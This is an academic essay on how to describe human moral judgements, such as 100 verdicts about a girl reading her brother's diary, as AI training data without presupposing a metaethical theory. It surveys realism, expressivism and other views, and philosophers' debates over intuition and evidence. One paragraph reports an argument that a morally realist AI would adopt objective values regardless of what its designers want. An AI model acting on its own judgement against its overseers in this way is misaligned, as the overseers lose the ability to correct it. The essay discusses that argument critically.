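# Specifying human moral judgements as training targets without assuming a metaethical theory

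## What does it mean to train a system on human moral judgements?

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which designers train a system to infer what people value from their judgements, choices or feedback, instead of writing those values into a program as rules. Many of these judgements are moral, such as the judgement that an act is wrong or acceptable. Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they make moral judgements. Some hold that people are reporting facts, others that they are expressing attitudes, and there are several other views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is. Anyone who trains a system on moral judgements has to describe them somehow, and could easily choose a description that only supporters of one view would accept. One possible solution is to describe the judgements with so few assumptions that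 supporters of every view could accept the description.

### Value learning and its targets

The case for training a system to learn values starts with how hard they are to write down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers an old proposal for a machine that recognises happiness in faces, voices and gestures and acts to produce as much of it as possible. A powerful machine with that goal would mostly make cheap animatronic figures with happy expressions, because nothing in the goal distinguishes them from people. Forbidding the figures would not help much, because the machine would pursue the same goal in the next-best way. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write down a formal criterion for a cat, but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Similarly, people might label outcomes as good or bad and leave the system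 to generalise. But labelled examples can also fail to capture what people intend. Soares retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woodland but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

How good the learned values must be depends on what the system will do with them. The essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. A narrow learner picks up the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner picks up the person's preferences about long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious version more technically, as learning an explicit utility function (a rule that scores possible courses of events) from human behaviour. The function must capture "what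 humans care about" closely enough that a system maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. The learned values would therefore have to be good enough to act on without further correction. The second essay offers this as a way of defining good behaviour, not as a full safety plan, and it assumes unlimited computing power and data.

An ambitious learner also has to go beyond anything people have shown it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of its author, who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. *What is narrow value learning?* says that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has met before, so in those cases there is no hidden preference to find. A scheduling assistant can copy its user, but a system that extends moral judgement to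 new cases needs a standard for a good extension. Metaethics starts to matter here, because a designer who thinks the answer already exists will choose a different standard from one who thinks people have yet to make up their minds.

A moral judgement is a state of mind, so a system can learn from it only indirectly. The people who collect the data record a verdict, meaning an answer to a moral question about a described case. From the verdicts, a designer constructs a training target, which is the quantity that the system learns to predict or satisfy. A target may be a single label for each case, a distribution of answers, or a reward. IEAI (2026), a research institute for AI ethics in Munich, lists several ways in which developers use human preferences to construct targets, including ranking, comparison, and trial and error with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a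 common method of the last sort, a language model produces two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. These choices are the target for a separate reward model, which learns to predict them and converts them into a score. That score is the target for the language model, which the developers adjust so that its responses score higher.

Researchers seldom explain what they take such targets to stand for. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The exact figures deserve some caution, because pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. That is only modestly better than chance,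 since one answer was much more common than the other. The general pattern would still hold if the counts were off by a fair amount.

### One hundred verdicts about a diary

Suppose a research team tells 100 people that Ana secretly read her brother's diary and asks each whether it was wrong. Seventy say yes and thirty say no. Metaethicists agree on the count but disagree about what the 70 are doing when they say yes.

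Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and that moral judgements can get them right. On this view, the 70 hold a belief about such a fact. If Ana did wrong, the 70 are correct and the 30 are mistaken, and those who judged that she did wrong would still be correct if there were only 5 of them. The size of the majority is at most evidence of whether she did wrong.

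Expressivists hold that moral statements primarily express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. On this view, the 70 oppose what Ana did, and the 30 do not, or not in the same way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version in which moral statements express more than feelings. To call an act wrong, on his account, is roughly to accept norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. The 70 accept norms that warrant guilt in Ana and resentment in her brother, and the 30 reject them.

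Relativists think that what the 70 are saying is true or false relative to a standard. If the standard is each speaker's own, the 70 and the 30 can all be right. If the standard is that of the speaker's society, and all 100 belong to the same society, one side has misjudged that standard.

Constructivists agree that there are correct answers, but hold that a procedure of reasoning determines them. For instance, the correct answer might be the one people would accept in a fair discussion. The 70 are right if that procedure would produce their verdict. On this view, all 100 people could be mistaken, but not about a fact that no reasoning could reach.

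Error theorists agree with realists that the 70 mean to state a moral fact, but they think there are no moral facts, so what the 70 say is false. The 30 are right if by "no" they only deny that Ana's act was wrong. If they mean that it was morally permissible, their answer is also false, because on this view nothing is morally permissible either.

The views in this list also divide into cognitivist and non-cognitivist ones. Cognitivists hold that moral sentences can be true or false and that to accept one is typically to have a belief. Non-cognitivists deny both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* splits this denial into a claim about language, that moral sentences have no substantial conditions under which they are true, and a claim about psychology, that the state of mind behind them is more like approval or desire than belief. Expressivism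 is the main non-cognitivist view. Realists and error theorists are cognitivists, though they disagree about whether any moral facts exist. Relativists and constructivists, as described above, are cognitivists too.

The sentence "the 70 are saying that they disapprove" describes subjectivism, not non-cognitivism. Subjectivism is a cognitivist theory, on which each of the 70 makes a true report about their own mind. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with dislike, which a person can state or can show by booing. Non-cognitivists think moral statements resemble the boo. Many present-day expressivists allow that moral statements may be true in some undemanding sense or that they express beliefs in a secondary way, which makes cognitivists and non-cognitivists harder to tell apart.

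### Neutral between which views?

A description is neutral if every theory in a stated dispute can accept it without giving up a claim that sets that theory apart. The word "neutral" has no definite meaning unless someone states the dispute.

If "believe" has the same sense in "the 70 believe that Ana did wrong" as in "believe that it rained", then realists, relativists, constructivists and error theorists can all accept this description of the 70, but a traditional expressivist cannot. The description is therefore neutral about whether any moral beliefs are true, but not about whether moral judgements are beliefs.

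Another possible description is "the 70 made a judgement that would not become mistaken merely because everyone came to approve of reading diaries". A realist will accept this. An expressivist who follows Simon Blackburn can too, because Blackburn's "quasi-realism" is an attempt to justify talking as realists do without accepting their metaphysics. They can treat the sentence as a further moral stance, an opposition to reading diaries that persists even if other people change their minds. But a relativist who ties wrongness to a society's approval has to reject it. So a description that is neutral between realism and expressivism may not be neutral among all five camps.

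Everyone can accept the bare record that 70 out of 100 people answered yes to a question containing the word "wrong". But that record leaves out nearly everything that made the answers worth collecting. It is harder to say how much a designer can add before supporters of some metaethical theory would reject the description.

### Metaethics, ethics and politics

By choosing a target, a designer can take sides on ethical and political questions as well as metaethical ones. The metaethical question is what moral judgements are. The ethical question is which of them are correct, and a designer who follows the majority and labels the diary case "wrong" trains the system as though the 70 were right. The political question is whose judgements count. The 100 people might all be parents, teenagers who keep diaries, or paid raters in one country, and each choice could produce a different split.

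These commitments vary independently. Two realists can disagree about Ana, and an expressivist can judge her as harshly as any realist. Neither realism nor expressivism settles whether her brother's opinion should count for more than a stranger's. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) makes one of these distinctions, separating the problem of how a machine could learn its ultimate values at all from the "distinctly ethical question" of which values people should want it to learn.

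Claims of neutrality in the technical literature often fail to distinguish a method from the data used with it. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues call their method "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", so long as people supply enough feedback. That may be true of the method, but it cannot be true of any particular dataset, because the feedback has to come from somebody. Ouyang and colleagues, in a 2022 paper also in the sample, are more open about this and describe their model as aligned to "a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers in the sample named no group. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that what people now call AI ethics is an extension of the ethics of designers and sometimes users, since engineers still decide which values a product will follow and how to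 train it to follow them.

Designers can postpone part of the ethical commitment by recording disagreement among respondents instead of choosing one answer. They have to make the political commitment as soon as they recruit the first respondent. But it is not obvious why anyone would need to settle metaethics before collecting or using the data.

### Why a designer might leave metaethics open

Developers have good reason not to guess whether non-cognitivism is correct. This theory of moral judgement dates from the 1920s and 1930s, and its defenders and critics are still refining their positions. No experiment in sight would decide between them, and a development team is unlikely to settle the question in the time it has to build a system.

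A wrong guess would also affect every verdict in the dataset and every new case the system judges, because it determines what the system treats a verdict as evidence of. If the designers assume realism, they would naturally treat the 100 verdicts as imperfect measurements of a single right answer, and the dissenters as noise. If there is no such answer, the system has discarded 30 people's attitudes as measurement error. If the designers instead assume relativism and fit a separate standard to each group, their system could never find a whole group mistaken, and if realism is true it will reproduce whatever errors the group makes.

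An extreme version appears in *Against Coercion* (2026), which discusses what alignment would amount to if moral realism were true. It argues that if moral values are objective, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent able to discover them, then the AI will adopt them "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". Human verdicts would matter only insofar as they tracked the objective values. A developer who relied on this argument and was wrong about either assumption would have neglected data that could have guided the system.

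Metaethical assumptions can enter without anyone noticing. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader objected to the phrase "true utility function" because it suggests that there is a best account of human mistakes that holds independently of human judgement. The person who replied conceded the assumption that a best account exists, and denied only that it had to be independent. The two shared a technical vocabulary but had understood it to make different metaethical claims. A commenter on another post, *Moral realism and AI alignment*, warned that metaphysical speculation in this field "risks hurting us if we speculate incorrectly".

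At least one developer, Anthropic, has tried to proceed without an answer. Its constitution for its Claude models says that the company cares less about Claude's "ethical theorizing" than about its ethical practice. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's reasoning that human agents "do not need to resolve these difficult philosophical questions" before trying to be ethical, and its hope that Claude does not either. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because people already have moral judgements when they try to be ethical, whereas a system acquires its judgements from a training target that somebody has to specify.

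*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), however, argues that anyone who reasons about alignment must adopt a position on moral facts, whether realism, anti-realism or scepticism, and should compare the dangers of each. It bases this on the conflicts among people's values and on a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) that a system cannot infer values from observed behaviour without some assumption about norms. The argument seems to prove less than the paper claims. A realist and an expressivist could make the same normative assumption about which of Ana's choices were slips, or about whose verdict prevails when people disagree. The result shows that a system needs something more than verdicts and choices to infer values, but not that this addition must include a theory of what moral judgements are.

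## Why would moral intuitions be neutral data only if described minimally?

A designer who leaves metaethics open still has to record something about the people who answered the diary question. Suppose that Maya, one of the 70 who said that Ana was wrong to read her brother's diary, answered as soon as she had read the case, without working through an argument. Her judgement was a moral intuition, which is a moral judgement, or an inclination to make one, that a person does not reach by conscious inference. Moral philosophers have long used such intuitions as data for their theories, and many of the verdicts in training sets probably come from intuitions too.

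The word "intuition" can itself suggest a theory. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, distinguishes two views that philosophers call intuitionism. One is a metaethical doctrine, associated with G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, that there are moral facts over and above the facts of nature. The other is a view about method, that moral thinking has to rely on intuitions at some point. An expressivist can accept the method, and so can a realist who thinks that moral facts are natural facts. So Maya's intuition can count as data without anyone supposing that she has a special faculty for detecting wrongness. Some philosophers do reject the method. R. M. Hare, for example, thought that "logic and the facts" were enough to settle moral questions, and he dismissed appeals to intuition as argument from received opinion. But that dispute is about how to argue in ethics, and its two sides do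 not correspond to realism and expressivism.

### The argument

Even if everyone can use intuitions as data, they may not be able to accept the same descriptions of them. The argument for describing intuitions minimally has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Data that are to decide between theories must be acceptable to supporters of all those theories.
2. Every richer description of a moral intuition, for instance as a perception, a belief or a desire, entails something that at least one metaethical theory denies.
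3. So no richer description can supply data for deciding between the theories.
4. So moral intuitions can serve as neutral data only under a minimal description, which leaves out every feature on which the theories disagree.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a description counts as richer here only if it includes a disputed feature. The question to investigate is how many of the features people naturally mention are disputed. The conclusion makes minimal description only a necessary condition for neutral data, so it would hold even if nothing useful remained after the disputed features were removed.

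### Do data have to be acceptable to everyone?

Premise 1 seems fair, because letting realists describe the evidence as perceptions of moral facts would rule out expressivism before the argument began. But one prominent account of philosophical data has a weaker requirement for neutrality. In *Is There A Sound Philosophical Method?*, which summarises part of their 2022 book *Philosophical Methodology*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call data the "common currency" of inquiry. They mean that data deserve every theorist's attention, though a theorist may reject a datum if they defend the rejection. Their book defines data, roughly, as pretheoretical considerations that inquirers collectively have good reason to believe. Landes, in a review of the book, describes data on this account as "theory-neutral". A datum is neutral in this sense because the reasons for believing it do not come from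 any of the competing theories, though it may still count against some of them.

In *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, Bengson lists candidates for data, including the claim that it is wrong to harvest an innocent person's organs to save five others. The datum is the moral claim itself, not the fact that most people accept it. An error theorist thinks the claim is false, so premise 1 would disqualify it. On the account that Bengson and his co-authors give, the claim still counts as data, and the error theorist has to explain why it should be excluded. Their account therefore weakens premise 1. Because they have realist sympathies, a reader might suspect them of choosing rules that favour realism. In the discussion under the summary, Bengson answered a similar worry by saying that nothing in their conception of data favours realist over anti-realist approaches, and Shafer-Landau denied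 that realism or any other theory should count as the default. The reply has some force, because although the organ case makes more work for error theorists than for realists, other data, such as how widely moral views differ, may make more work for realists.

A designer can meet a stricter standard than these philosophers set, because a dataset contains a different kind of datum. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke distinguishes the content of an intuition from the fact that someone has it. He is answering Peter Singer's objection that a moral theory should not try to explain why people think as they do. Bedke agrees, but says the theory is meant to explain the contents, such as why it would be wrong to kill the patient. An astronomer likewise wants to explain where a planet was, not only why she observed it there. A dataset of verdicts, however, consists of facts about what people judged. An error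 theorist who denies that Ana did wrong can still accept that Maya judged Ana to have done wrong.

The designer also does not need data that can decide between metaethical theories. The first premise can therefore be weakened to the claim that a designer who takes no side in metaethics must describe intuitions in terms that supporters of every competing theory could accept. This follows from what it means to take no side, whatever philosophers conclude about data in general. The argument then applies only to designers who want to leave metaethics open. Timothy Williamson, who argues that philosophers cannot count on having neutral evidence, might doubt that even these designers could meet the requirement.

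There is some reason to hold training data to the stricter standard. Opponents can challenge a contentious datum that a philosopher puts forward, but if a designer writes a theory into the labels, the system simply learns to fit them.

### A ladder of descriptions

The six descriptions of Maya below are ordered roughly from those that assume the most about metaethics to those that assume the least. Each is about what her judgement consists in. A survey could also record any opinions she has about metaethics, but a philosopher can accept that she holds those opinions without sharing them. The table uses words such as "see", "believe" and "fact" in their strong senses, not the weaker ones that some expressivists accept.

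| Description of Maya | What it adds | Who has to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that Ana did wrong | Ana did wrong, and Maya has detected it | Error theorists, traditional expressivists, and anyone who thinks Ana did nothing wrong |
| She believes in a fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, that Ana did wrong | Her judgement is a belief, and its content is what realists say it is | Expressivists, relativists and constructivists |
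| She disapproves of what Ana did | Her judgement is an attitude | Realists, relativists, constructivists and error theorists |
| She is moved to avoid such acts | Her judgement brings motivation with it | Anyone who thinks a moral judgement can leave a person unmoved, including many realists |
| She judges that Ana did wrong | Nothing in dispute, if "judges" covers beliefs and attitudes alike | Nobody, on that reading |
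| She answered "wrong" | Only that she gave this answer | Nobody |

The word "sees" commits the description to an ethical claim as well as a metaethical one, because a person can see that something is so only if it is so. A realist among the 30 who said no would therefore reject this description as firmly as an error theorist would. But error theorists can accept the next description, since it does not imply that Maya's belief is true.

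"She disapproves" is harder to classify because it can mean two things. Nearly everyone would agree that Maya disapproves of what Ana did, if that means only that disapproval accompanies her judgement. But the four cognitivist camps in the table reject the claim that the disapproval is the judgement. A designer can record how strongly Maya disapproves without taking a side, as long as they don't treat her disapproval as all there is to her judgement.

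The dispute over motivation also divides philosophers within the same camp. Some realists hold that anyone who judges an act wrong must be at least slightly moved to avoid it, while others think a depressed or cynical person could make the same judgement without being moved at all. A designer might therefore check that a description has supporters in all five camps and still exclude a large group of philosophers.

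"She judges that Ana did wrong" is a neutral description only if readers agree that "judges" doesn't imply a belief-like state. Kriegel, in *Moral Judgment and the Content-Attitude Distinction*, notes that philosophers in this debate use "judgment" in this broader sense. He follows the usage but finds it aberrant, since he thinks the word "clearly names a paradigmatically cognitive state". An engineer may well read the word as Kriegel would, so the specification has to state the broader meaning.

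Kriegel also collects four ways in which philosophers distinguish cognitive states from non-cognitive ones, which are a useful checklist of what to leave out of a minimal description. Two are whether the state is more like a belief or a desire, and whether the mind has to fit the world or the world has to fit the mind. The other two are whether the state functions mainly in inference or in motivation, and whether its being fitting depends on its content being true. A designer who answers any of these questions about Maya's state of mind has probably ruled out somebody's metaethical theory.

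### Seven markers of a moral intuition

Researchers who want to detect intuitions need to say a good deal about them. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* sets out to help experimenters find out whether people really have the intuition that consequentialism asks too much. (In the version at issue, consequentialism requires people always to do whatever has the best consequences.) The paper treats intuitions as seemings, which are states in which something appears to be so. A seeming can persist in someone who knows better, as when two lines of equal length go on looking unequal. A moral intuition, on this account, has seven markers:

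- it does not come from conscious inference;
- it arises spontaneously;
- it is non-doxastic, meaning that it is not a belief;
- it has a distinctive feel;
- it does not rest on the senses;
- it motivates by itself;
- it is stable over time.

At least two of these markers assume positions that some philosophers reject. The paper uses the claim that intuitions are not beliefs to separate them from moral judgements, which it suggests may be beliefs that intuitions help to cause. But it acknowledges that other philosophers hold that intuitions are beliefs. The claim about motivation has larger consequences. If moral intuitions are cognitive and motivate by themselves, then some cognitive states can move a person without a separate desire, which followers of David Hume deny.

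The paper's example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought not to help the slave Jim escape but helps him anyway. The paper interprets Finn as moved by his intuition, not by his moral belief. An expressivist might instead say that Finn's real moral judgement is the one he acts on, whatever he tells himself. Anyone who includes the markers in a description of Finn has already chosen between these readings.

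This is not a fault in the paper, which does not aim to be neutral and says that it takes its view of intuitions as given. Its proposals for experiments are encouraging for a designer who does aim to be neutral, because the markers that are easiest to test are ones that no metaethical theory has much reason to dispute. These are spontaneity and stability, for which the paper has established tools. Experimenters can put people under time pressure or give them a second task at the same time, and then check whether the quick response survives reflection. To detect motivation and the distinctive feel, which are more contested, the paper suggests looking at moral emotions, but with reservations. A designer who drops these two markers therefore loses little that anyone could have measured reliably.

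Some philosophers have tried to describe intuitions before theorising about them. Bedke describes an intuition as a state in which some content seems true. He calls this description "a-theoretical" and compares it to identifying water as the clear, drinkable stuff before anyone knew its chemistry. It assumes much less than the seven markers do, but a traditional expressivist could still object to the word "true". Perhaps nothing seemed true to Maya, and she was simply opposed to what Ana did.

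Bengson similarly begins with observations about how people respond to thought experiments. Something strikes them consciously and immediately, and they may or may not then endorse it. He then argues that these observations fit badly with the theory that people infer such responses from existing beliefs. Defenders can accept the observations and try to explain them, or give reasons for rejecting some. In this kind of dispute, the two sides can agree on how to describe the responses but disagree about what explains them.

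### Does moral experience favour a theory?

*Gripped by authority* (Horgan and Timmons, 2018) recounts the philosopher Jean Hampton's attempt to describe only how a moral judgement feels to the person making it. She said that moral reasons feel like directives and have a compelling quality even for someone who hates what they direct, and she called this description "minimalist and metaphysically neutral". She then argued that only a non-naturalist form of realism fits the experience, because the authority of moral reasons feels as though it comes from outside us and cannot be thrown off.

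Horgan and Timmons accept much of Hampton's description but draw a different conclusion from it. Their example is Clive, a composer in an Ian McEwan novel, who is out walking when he sees a man attacking a woman. He slips away to save the melody in his head. On their reading, he experiences her need for help as a compelling reason to intervene even as he leaves. They argue that this experience grips him regardless of what he already wants, and that it presents itself as a justification that overrides his wishes and any convention.

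Horgan and Timmons think that realists have trouble explaining the grip of moral judgements, because realists treat them as factual beliefs, and that traditional expressivists have trouble explaining their justification, because expressivists treat them as something like desires. They favour their own theory, "cognitivist expressivism", on which moral judgements are a distinct kind of mental state and their authority is part of how they feel.

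If the same experience can lead careful philosophers to opposite theories, it probably does not settle by itself which theory is right. The philosophers disagree about what would explain it. "Neutral" can mean either that supporters of every theory accept a description or that the description favours no theory. A description of Clive's experience might be neutral in the first sense but not the second. A designer needs only a description that everyone can accept, but philosophers also need it to favour some theories over others, so that it can help them choose.

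Even so, a designer should not describe every moral judgement as having felt authority. Horgan and Timmons say only that people typically experience moral judgements this way. Clive is watching an assault, whereas Maya is answering a question about a stranger's diary and may feel no such authority. If that feeling were required, her verdict and many others like it would be excluded from the data.

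In *Perspective Lost?*, Fischer objects to drawing metaphysical conclusions from moral experience alone. His main target is David Enoch, who contrasts two kinds of conflict. If Mark wants Italian food and Anna wants Indian, it seems that they should give both preferences equal weight. If two people disagree about whether to admit refugees, each thinks the other is mistaken. Enoch argues that non-natural moral facts best explain this difference. Fischer replies with a story about Danielle, who studies disgust only by attending to how it feels and concludes that disgustingness is a non-natural property. When a friend tells her that disgust helps people avoid infection, she should become less confident in her conclusion. Similarly, evidence from outside moral experience could change how plausible a theory of morality is. Arguing from experience alone assumes that such evidence is irrelevant,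 which opponents of non-naturalism deny.

Fischer does not claim to have such evidence about morality. He offers only a hypothetical story in which moral deliberation evolved to help people manage conflicting desires. He concedes that Enoch discusses evolution later in his book, but complains that Enoch should not have rated his own theory so highly before doing so. This complaint is less convincing, because the order in which someone considers the evidence should not matter if they weigh all of it. But Fischer is right that a theory about an experience goes beyond the experience. "It seemed to Maya that the 30 were mistaken" could be an accurate report of how things struck her, but "Maya detected a fact that the 30 had missed" is an interpretation and does not belong in the data.

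### What the barest description lets in

A minimal description omits only the disputed features, so it can include more than the bare record that Maya answered "wrong". That record would be just as accurate if she had picked the first option to finish a paid survey quickly, copied the person beside her, or not known what the English word means. It would also fit a program that printed "wrong" in reply to every question. Realists and expressivists would agree that none of these is a moral judgement, so a description that fits them as well as it fits Maya's judgement leaves out something that nobody disputes.

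A minimal description must still include at least the content of the judgement, since Maya's answer is about what Ana did and expresses a moral objection to it. If Maya meant that reading diaries is risky, or that the question contained an error, she did not make the judgement the researchers were asking about. The description must also include sincerity, because the answer has to reflect what Maya actually thinks, and some stability, because an unstable answer may reflect little more than how someone asked the question.

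Moral intuitions need to be stable, but leading questions can change them. Lenman recalls a scene in the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* in which a senior civil servant shows a colleague how opinion polls work. He asks about youth unemployment, crime and discipline, and the colleague ends up supporting the return of National Service. He then asks about war and about teaching young people to kill, and the colleague ends up opposing it. The colleague has learned that he had no settled view. Lenman does not conclude that intuitions are worthless, but only judgements that survive scrutiny carry much weight.

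Experiments have found smaller effects of the same kind. In a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, which Bedke describes, people had to choose between the lives of a smaller and a larger group. On average they slightly disagreed with an action when the wording mentioned killing and slightly agreed when it mentioned saving. The order of the cases also affected the answers, but Bedke points out that it changed how strongly people approved of an action without turning approval into disapproval, and that one set of cases showed no order effect. A designer could therefore have good evidence that Maya is against what Ana did but poor evidence of how strongly. To find out, the designer would have to ask her more than once and in different words.

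### Are content, sincerity and stability neutral?

Each of the three can be defined in a way that takes sides. Kriegel gives a reason to think that "Maya is in a state with the content that Ana did wrong" does so. He compares believing that it was wrong to lie to Smith with feeling guilty about lying to Smith. Wrongness is part of what the believer thinks, whereas the person who feels guilty may be thinking only of the lie, and the feeling is itself a way of taking the lie to be wrong. Kriegel calls both states moral judgements and argues that the belief is cognitive and the guilt is not. If he is right, a description that puts wrongness into the content fits people who believe that Ana did wrong but leaves out people who are simply indignant at her.

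A more careful description would say that Maya morally evaluates Ana's reading of the diary as wrong, without saying whether the evaluation belongs to the content of Maya's mental state or to her attitude. This still relies on the word "moral", which Kriegel deliberately leaves undefined. He thinks philosophers of every persuasion need the notion and grasp it intuitively well enough to talk to one another. An intuitive grasp is probably good enough for a case like the diary, but less so for a dataset that mixes moral questions with questions of etiquette or religious observance.

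People often define sincerity as saying what you believe, and a traditional expressivist could not apply that to moral statements. A neutral definition is that Maya is sincere if she gives her answer because she is in the state of mind that such an answer normally expresses, whatever kind of state that is. Realists and expressivists would look for much the same evidence, such as whether she gives the same answer in private and whether she had anything to gain by it.

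Realists and expressivists might still disagree about unusual people. Suppose a man says that reading diaries is wrong but doesn't object to anyone doing it, himself included. Some realists would call him sincere but indifferent. An expressivist would more likely say that he is only repeating what other people call wrong. The definition of sincerity is neutral, but the two sides apply it differently to this man. A designer can mark such cases as unclear, and they are probably rare in a survey about diaries.

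Stability has a weaker and a stronger form. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* requires only that an intuition last, and distinguishes intuitions from considered moral judgements, which people endorse on reflection. Lenman is interested in considered judgements, and for him scrutiny includes finding out where a judgement came from. He imagines feeling uneasy on hearing that somebody often gives to charity, then discovering that two psychologists had hypnotised him to feel disgust at the word "often". He says it would be sensible to revise his judgement, even though he might have given the same answer for weeks before the discovery and so met the weaker requirement.

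The weaker requirement, that Maya should give the same answer next week and when someone rewords the question, is neutral in metaethics because attitudes can last just as beliefs can. It is a condition for collecting a judgement, not for being one, since even a brief flash of indignation is a moral judgement while it lasts. The stronger requirement is more contentious because somebody has to decide which kinds of scrutiny count. Singer argues that the evolutionary origin of some intuitions discredits them. Lenman replies that evolution may also explain some of our finest traits, and that people tend to find a debunking explanation convincing when they already doubt what it debunks. A designer who admitted only the intuitions that survive Singer's kind of scrutiny would be taking a position in ethics, even if not in metaethics. It is better to make that choice openly at a later stage than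 to build it into the description, where it would be hard to see.

On this account, a minimal description of Maya would be something like "Maya sincerely holds Ana's reading of the diary to be morally wrong, and gives the same answer when asked again in other words." "Holds" covers both beliefs and attitudes. One click on a survey form is not enough to support this description, because it shows only which answer Maya chose. Someone still has to check that she understood the question, meant her answer and would give it again.

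## Is any description of a moral judgement neutral?

All five metaethical camps can accept the minimal description of Maya, but two philosophers give reasons to doubt that this makes it neutral. Timothy Williamson argues that any evidence in philosophy can be disputed. Patrick Clipsham argues that theories of what moral judgements are carry moral commitments of their own. A further, practical difficulty is that someone has to decide which of people's answers are moral judgements.

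### Can inquirers always agree on their evidence?

People who disagree about a theory may still hope to agree about the evidence for it. Williamson states a version of this hope, which he calls Evidence Neutrality, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Cloos quotes it in *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality* (2009) as the principle that "whether a proposition constitutes evidence is in principle uncontentiously decidable", meaning that a community of inquirers "can always in principle achieve common knowledge" of whether any given proposition is evidence for their inquiry. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

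Williamson thinks the principle is false. He holds that evidence consists of facts, most of which are not about anyone's mind, so a person who disputes a fact can also dispute that it is evidence. Some metaphysicians, for instance, deny that there are mountains, so they will not accept the existence of mountains as evidence for anything. They can agree only that people believe there are mountains. In the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous, a person has a justified true belief but seems not to know. Most philosophers treat such a case as evidence that knowledge is more than justified true belief. A critic who thinks this reaction is a cultural prejudice will likewise reject the evidence, but can still accept that most philosophers react this way.

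Anyone who insists on evidence that all parties accept therefore tends to fall back on facts about what people believe or are inclined to believe. Williamson calls this psychologising evidence. He objects that it leaves philosophers with no obvious way to get from a premise about their own minds to a conclusion about something else, such as knowledge.

The retreat may not even end the disagreement. Williamson argues that there is almost nothing people can always detect when it is present, and that even their own evidence is no exception. If one person cannot always tell what their evidence is, a community can hardly do better. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, rejects the "impossible ideal of unproblematically identifiable evidence" and asks philosophers to stop using talk of intuition to hide that others can always contest their evidence.

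### Three replies to Williamson

Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the weaker reading, inquirers can agree on which propositions are relevant to a question. On the stronger one, they can also agree on which answer each proposition supports. Weatherson defends only the weaker reading, and he uses it to answer Williamson's argument about extremists. A sceptic about reason challenges so much that hardly any shared evidence remains to use against them. David Lewis admitted to being in the same position with philosophers who think some contradictions are true. He was sure they were wrong, but could not show it from premises they accepted.

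Weatherson answers that people can share evidence without sharing rules for drawing conclusions from it. He draws this distinction from Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts that p, and that if p then q, but wants a further premise to justify concluding q. Achilles supplies one, the tortoise asks for another, and they never reach q. Weatherson concludes that a reasoner must at some point follow a rule without further justification for it. He and a believer in true contradictions can therefore agree that the view implies a contradiction. Weatherson infers that the view is false, while his opponent accepts the same evidence but rejects that inference.

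Inquirers can share evidence without sharing rules for reasoning from it, and this describes metaethics fairly well. A realist and an expressivist can both accept that Maya objects to what Ana did, then reason from it to different theories. This is only a modest defence of neutrality, because such inquirers may never agree on anything beyond the evidence.

Cloos replies that if a person's evidence can include falsehoods, people need not agree that a proposition is true before they count it as evidence. He therefore revises the principle to require that inquirers could in theory agree on whether a proposition is relevant to the hypothesis. In his example, two people agree that 40 million Americans lack health insurance. One thinks this shows a need for reform, while the other thinks it doesn't, because many of the uninsured do not want insurance. Cloos wants them to examine how each supports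 their claims, which they can do without falling back on what they believe.

That is good advice, but it makes neutrality harder to achieve. Cloos requires the two to agree on how the figure bears on reform, which people often dispute even when they agree on the number. This requirement is close to the stronger reading that Weatherson does not defend.

A third reply defends intuitions directly. *Evidence and Intuition* (*Episteme*, 2012) argues that philosophers can treat intuitions as crucial evidence on almost any view of what evidence is, including Williamson's view that a person's evidence is all and only what they know, and that this need not lead to scepticism. The compatibility claim is plausible, because Maya can know that she has an intuition, and what she knows is evidence on Williamson's view. That leaves open how well her intuition supports the conclusion that Ana did wrong, which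 is where Williamson sees the gap.

### Why a designer can accept the retreat

A philosopher who wants to know whether Ana did wrong has to cross the gap that Williamson describes. A designer doesn't retreat by turning to facts about people's minds, because a dataset of verdicts records those facts. The designer faces the gap only when somebody uses the dataset to decide how a system should act.

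Weatherson gives the example of Peter Singer's case for vegetarianism, which uses the premise that people do not need meat for a healthy diet. If someone replaced this premise with "intuitively, people do not need meat for a healthy diet", the argument would fail, because the support for the premise comes from nutrition science. But if a designer replaces "Ana did wrong" with "Maya holds that Ana did wrong", the dataset still contains everything it was meant to contain.

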